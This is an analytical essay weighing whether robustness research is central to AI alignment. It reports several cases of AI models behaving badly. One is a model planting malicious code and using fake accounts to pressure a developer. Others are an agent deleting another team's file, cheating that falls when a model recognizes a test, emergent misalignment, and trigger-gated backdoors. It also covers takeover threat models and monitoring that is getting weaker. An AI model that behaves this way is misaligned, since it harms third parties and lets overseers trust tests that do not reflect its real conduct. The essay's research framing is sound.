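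Markets are less able to punish failures that nobody notices until long after the sale. In Critch's 2021 story about automated companies, the businesses eventually ruin their own shareholders. A critic asked how that fitted with his confidence that incentives would keep each system aligned with its owner. Critch replied that he imagined an automated chief executive aligned well enough to keep its board happy in the short run. This is a sensible answer, but if companies have a reason to build systems that satisfy their owners this year, and none to check where the same systems will lead in 20 years, the incentive doesn't cover the kind of robustness needed to prevent the outcome in the story.

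An agent can also conceal a failure, or the harm can fall on someone else. The agent that deleted another team's file in Gray Swan's tests did free up the space, so the user who had asked for space might have been satisfied. This is the kind of externality Critch worried about in his interview, although only one AI system was involved. Sycophancy is worse in one respect, because the customer may enjoy it and keep using the product.

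Regulation can make companies care about some of these cases. For example, Waymo now has a strong reason to handle freeway construction zones properly, even if its passengers never complained about them. But regulators learn mostly from accidents, and no one would survive an extinction to learn from it. Regulation can therefore give companies a reason to prevent extinction only if smaller failures happen first and are similar enough to serve as a warning.

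### How the 2030 forecast looks now

Critch forecast a neglect score of 1 out of 10 for 2030, so he expected progress to nearly catch up with the need. But the need is growing too. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised. Longer tasks also require greater reliability. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and any failure ruins the task, an agent finishes 50 steps about 95% of the time but 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. To finish 1,000 steps 95% of the time, it would have to fail about 20 times less often at each step.

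In late 2026, a score of 1 already looks about right for mild, visible changes in conditions, such as a renamed data field or a tool that stops responding. Companies had good reasons to deal with these and largely did. There is much less sign of progress on rare, delayed or concealed failures, which matter more for existential safety. If one number has to cover both, Critch's score of 3 for 2020 still fits better than his forecast of 1 for 2030, though just over three years remain for it to fall.

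## Has robustness become more central to alignment since 2020?

A company can check a chatbot for lies while training it, but the chatbot also has to stay honest afterward, with people and on subjects that never came up in the tests. In his comment on Critch's post, Christiano suspected that their core disagreement was about how to make sure a system keeps some property P, such as honesty, when people can test for P only in training. Robustness deserves a low score if keeping P is the easy part, but not if much of the danger comes from systems that behave well in training and badly later. Critch replied about release dates and didn't address this question.

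In his comment, Shah considers a law that forbids chatbots from passing themselves off as human. To comply, engineers need a training signal that rewards the right behavior, which they might get by having people demonstrate it, compare answers or correct mistakes. Shah calls getting this signal the *specification problem*. Robustness research would then make the behavior hold in situations unlike those in training. He expected the two together to work in this case within a decade, so that language systems would almost never deceive people into thinking they were human.

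If Shah is right, even the areas that Critch rated highly depend on robustness. A lending system that treats applicants fairly only while the economy resembles its training data doesn't meet a demand for fairness. But Critch never denied that society needs robust systems. He thought companies would work on them anyway, so the need alone doesn't mean that a researcher who worries about extinction should.

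Critch had already made an argument close to Christiano's. Five months before the post, he and Krueger warned in ARCHES that safety techniques which work on present-day AI but fail on more powerful AI "could yield a false sense of security". They called the question of which techniques will generalize an important source of research problems. Their concern was using a method on more powerful systems than it was designed for, while Christiano's was a single system meeting new conditions. The difficulty is much the same, because in both cases the evidence comes from safer conditions than those in which it has to hold.

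### Competence and goals

A delivery robot that has never encountered snow might get stuck in it, which is a failure of competence. It might also drive through the snow well but deliver the parcel to the wrong house, which is closer to goal misgeneralization.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Krueger, Critch's co-author on ARCHES, also worked on this paper. Its best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, but the rest of the level kept changing, so the agent couldn't memorize a route.

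Then the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent could still jump over obstacles and dodge enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end of the level. In training, going right had always led to the coin, so the agent's seemingly perfect record couldn't be used to tell whether it had learned to go right or to get the coin.

In a later rerun, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin 59.13% of the time. This is weak evidence that it learned to seek the coin, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. A baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time, and the difference of 3.63 percentage points may mean only that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

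In CoinRun, the problem was easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues found that random coin positions in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior, and more variety helped further. Shah and a different group of colleagues then repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They found that if the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the training levels, the agent learned to find it anywhere in a level. But the researchers knew they needed to vary the coin's position. The developers of a general-purpose assistant don't have a list of everything that stayed constant in training and might matter later.

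Sometimes the training data doesn't determine which goal is right. In another of the 2021 experiments, an agent trained to go to a yellow line in a maze then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted it to go to lines or to yellow things.

The formal definition of goal misgeneralization uses the agent's behavior, without guessing what is happening inside it. It compares two probabilities of the agent's trajectory τ, meaning everything that happens when it acts in the new conditions. The first, p_agent(τ), is the probability of τ if the agent is pursuing some reward function, and the second, p_device(τ), is the probability if it is following an arbitrary rule. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average, p_agent(τ) is greater than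 p_device(τ). Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a large neural network, so the researchers checked the definition in a small grid world.

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to cause arbitrarily bad results, while an incompetent agent causes accidents. Customers may also fail to notice the problem, because a system that competently pursues the wrong goal can look as if it is working.

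### What counts as robustness?

Critch's classification put this problem partly under agent foundations, which he rated somewhat more helpful than robustness and far more neglected. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, published in 2019 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, concerns trained systems whose own objectives differ from the objective used to train them, and Critch recommended it under agent foundations. An early version of the CoinRun paper called the phenomenon "objective robustness failure", so the same problem could count as either robustness or agent foundations.

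Part of the apparent change in opinion since 2020 is therefore a change in what "robustness" covers. This doesn't explain all of it, because Critch described the area broadly enough to include an agent that goes wrong when someone moves a coin. But the introductory papers he recommended were mostly about detecting unfamiliar inputs or mistaken outputs, so someone who now calls robustness central to alignment may mean a different research area from the one he scored.

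One of those introductory papers was by Dan Hendrycks, who took a much more favorable view of this kind of work. In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside reviewed open problems in AI safety with existential risk in mind, and rated each area's importance from one to three dots. They gave three to adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to cause mistakes), arguing that safe superintelligence requires high reliability. They imagined one AI system scoring outcomes by how well they fit human values, while another searches for outcomes that score highly. If the first system has weaknesses, the second may find and exploit them instead of pursuing anything people value.

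They also gave three dots to detecting unfamiliar inputs, which they filed under monitoring, but nine of the 12 areas they rated got three dots, so the rating hardly sets robustness apart. They largely agreed with Critch on neglect. Adversarial robustness got only one dot because so many researchers already worked on it, although detection got two. They also noted that research on robustness to attacks rarely makes AI more capable in general, and that adversarial training makes image recognition less accurate on ordinary images. This is some reassurance for anyone who worries that safety research speeds up AI development, but Critch worried about earlier deployment, which doesn't require AI to be more capable in general.

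Benjamin Plaut, of the Berkeley center where Critch has worked, goes further in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda that includes results from 2026. Plaut argues that many safety failures are failures under distribution shift. Developers presumably wouldn't have deployed a system if they had seen serious misbehavior in training, so if it misbehaves in use, the likely reason is some difference between the two settings. Even a system that deliberately pretends to be safe fits this account, because it misbehaves only when supervision ends, which is a change in conditions.

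Plaut thinks that distribution shift is unavoidable and that training can't prepare a system for all of it. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear table might later find a vase in the way. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase is good, bad or unimportant. Plaut wants the robot to notice that it is uncertain and ask for help.

Plaut and his collaborators tried this in CoinRun, where the agent could hand over to a mentor who knew the real goal. Several sophisticated methods of detecting unfamiliar conditions did no better than asking for help at random. The two best methods were simple. One asked whenever no action seemed clearly best, and the other asked with a fixed probability at every step. The fixed-probability method works because an agent that has been playing for a long time has probably missed the coin, and in CoinRun it does no harm to run to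 the wall first. Plaut calls the success "moderate" at best. These results support Critch's low score more than they count against it. The problem may be central to safety, but some of the field's established methods barely helped in a video game where only the coin's position had changed.

Plaut also lists failures that his account doesn't cover. Some faults were already present in training, but were too rare for anyone to notice or seemed acceptable. Privacy problems are mostly a separate matter. Several agents can cause harm together even if each one, considered alone, behaves safely. This last exception includes much of what worried Critch most.

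### From safe tests to dangerous situations

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a particularly demanding form of the problem in a September 2025 talk at the University of Texas at Austin. He calls a situation a *dangerous input* if an AI system in it could choose to disempower humanity and would have a real chance of succeeding. All other situations are safe inputs. Developers can train and test a system on safe inputs as much as they like, but it has to behave well the first time it meets a dangerous one, because they couldn't retrain it after it had taken over the world.

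Carlsmith doesn't think this is hopeless. He is confident that his friend Bob wouldn't shoot him if he handed Bob a gun, even though Bob has never had the chance. He also recommends that developers change one thing at a time, by making a system more capable while it still has no dangerous options, getting to know it, and only then deploying it.

Carlsmith's solution has four steps. The system must follow instructions when developers test it on safe inputs. It must not be faking good behavior to mislead them. Developers must understand how its behavior generalizes well enough to rule out other failures on dangerous inputs. They must also give it instructions that forbid going rogue. Most of this is a version of Christiano's question about P, though Carlsmith doesn't much mind whether people call it an out-of-distribution problem.

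His subject is narrower than Critch's, since he says he is talking about something like a violent robot rebellion rather than a gradual loss of human control. Carlsmith and Plaut both make generalization central, but they set aside dangers that are prominent in Critch's case for a low score.

A 2025 experiment shows how hard it can be to predict how a model will generalize. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with code that has a security flaw and doesn't mention the flaw. Although the examples had nothing to do with ethics or the future of humanity, the model afterward sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave users malicious advice. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

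The misalignment didn't appear when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, so the flawed code alone wasn't the cause. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger. It then gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know about it could easily have concluded that the model was safe.

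This is good evidence for Christiano's view that keeping P isn't the easy part, but weaker evidence against Critch. The researchers chose the harmful training data deliberately, and in the main experiment the results were obvious to anyone who asked the right questions. A company that sells chatbots also has a strong incentive to prevent them from praising slavery.

### When the model suspects a test

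Faked good behavior, the subject of Carlsmith's second step, is harder to study because a model might recognize that it is being studied. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. Evidence of it doesn't prove that the model would have behaved worse if it hadn't recognized the study.

Anthropic tries to measure how often evaluation awareness affects what its Claude models do. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. But cheema points out that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much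 the awareness changed the behavior, or even in which direction.

A small experiment gives some idea of how much recognizing a test can change a model's behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced the rate to 7%. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Still, if every test were as easy to recognize as the one with the added line, the developer would measure a cheating rate about a fifth of the real one.

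Even the five million clean trials that Critch's million-operations example seemed to require would be worth little if the model recognized all of them as trials. Apollo Research (2026), which studies AI deception, adds that evaluation awareness may become harder to detect, since more capable models will probably be better at hiding it.

Models can also behave worse when they suspect a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software by targeting real people unconnected to the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a developer into approving the code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model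 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results.

XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause is improved training or awareness of being tested. This is a real case of Christiano's question, since two organizations with good access to the models can't agree on whether good behavior in a test will continue outside it.

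If tests are less informative, developers can try to monitor AI agents in use and stop them before they do harm. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

Evaluation awareness makes it hard to argue that robustness is a minor problem that industry will solve for its own reasons, because a company may not know it has the problem. This doesn't show that the research Critch scored in 2020 was more useful than he thought, since that research was largely about helping a system notice when conditions had changed. With evaluation awareness, the model may already notice the change, and developers need its behavior to stay the same anyway.

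### Critch's later estimates

Critch now puts a large probability on the danger that Carlsmith describes. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he gave about a 35% chance that humanity will go extinct after losing control of one of the first few AI systems with general, human-like abilities. He placed most of that risk before 2030, and said that people working hard on AI obedience were helping with much of it. He thought the risk could be reduced mainly by regulation that prohibits fully automated AI research but permits a broad range of other uses.

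Critch gave a further 50% to what he calls *industrial dehumanization*. In this scenario, companies gradually automate mining, manufacturing, freight and other industries until these form an economy that can run without people, who then die from pollution, lack of resources or war. He argues that obedient AI doesn't prevent this, because some of the people giving the orders won't mind. He expects between 1% and 10% of humanity to tolerate the process, and says he has met a surprising number of AI developers who seem to accept human extinction for the sake of other goals.

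That leaves a 15% chance of survival. His figures also imply that if obedience research eliminated loss of control and changed nothing else, humanity's chance of survival would rise to only about 23%. Out of 100 possible futures, 65 avoid loss of control, and humanity survives industrial dehumanization in 15 of those 65. Eliminating industrial dehumanization instead would raise the chance of survival to 65%.

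An increase of eight percentage points would still be an enormous achievement. Robustness would deserve some of the credit, since a system that obeys only in familiar conditions could still escape control. Critch didn't say how much credit robustness would deserve, and the post doesn't give it a new score.
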